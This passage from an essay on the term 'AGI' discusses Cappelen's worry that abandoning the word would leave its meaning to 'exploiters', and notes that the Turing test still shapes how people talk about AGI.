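Partial abandonment has a drawback, however. If careful writers gave up "AGI", people who use the word only for the feelings it stirs up would have more influence over what the public takes it to mean. Cappelen calls such people *exploiters*.

People may also keep the idea of AGI after dropping the term. Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but a 2026 article in *Science*, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people discuss AGI and superintelligence.
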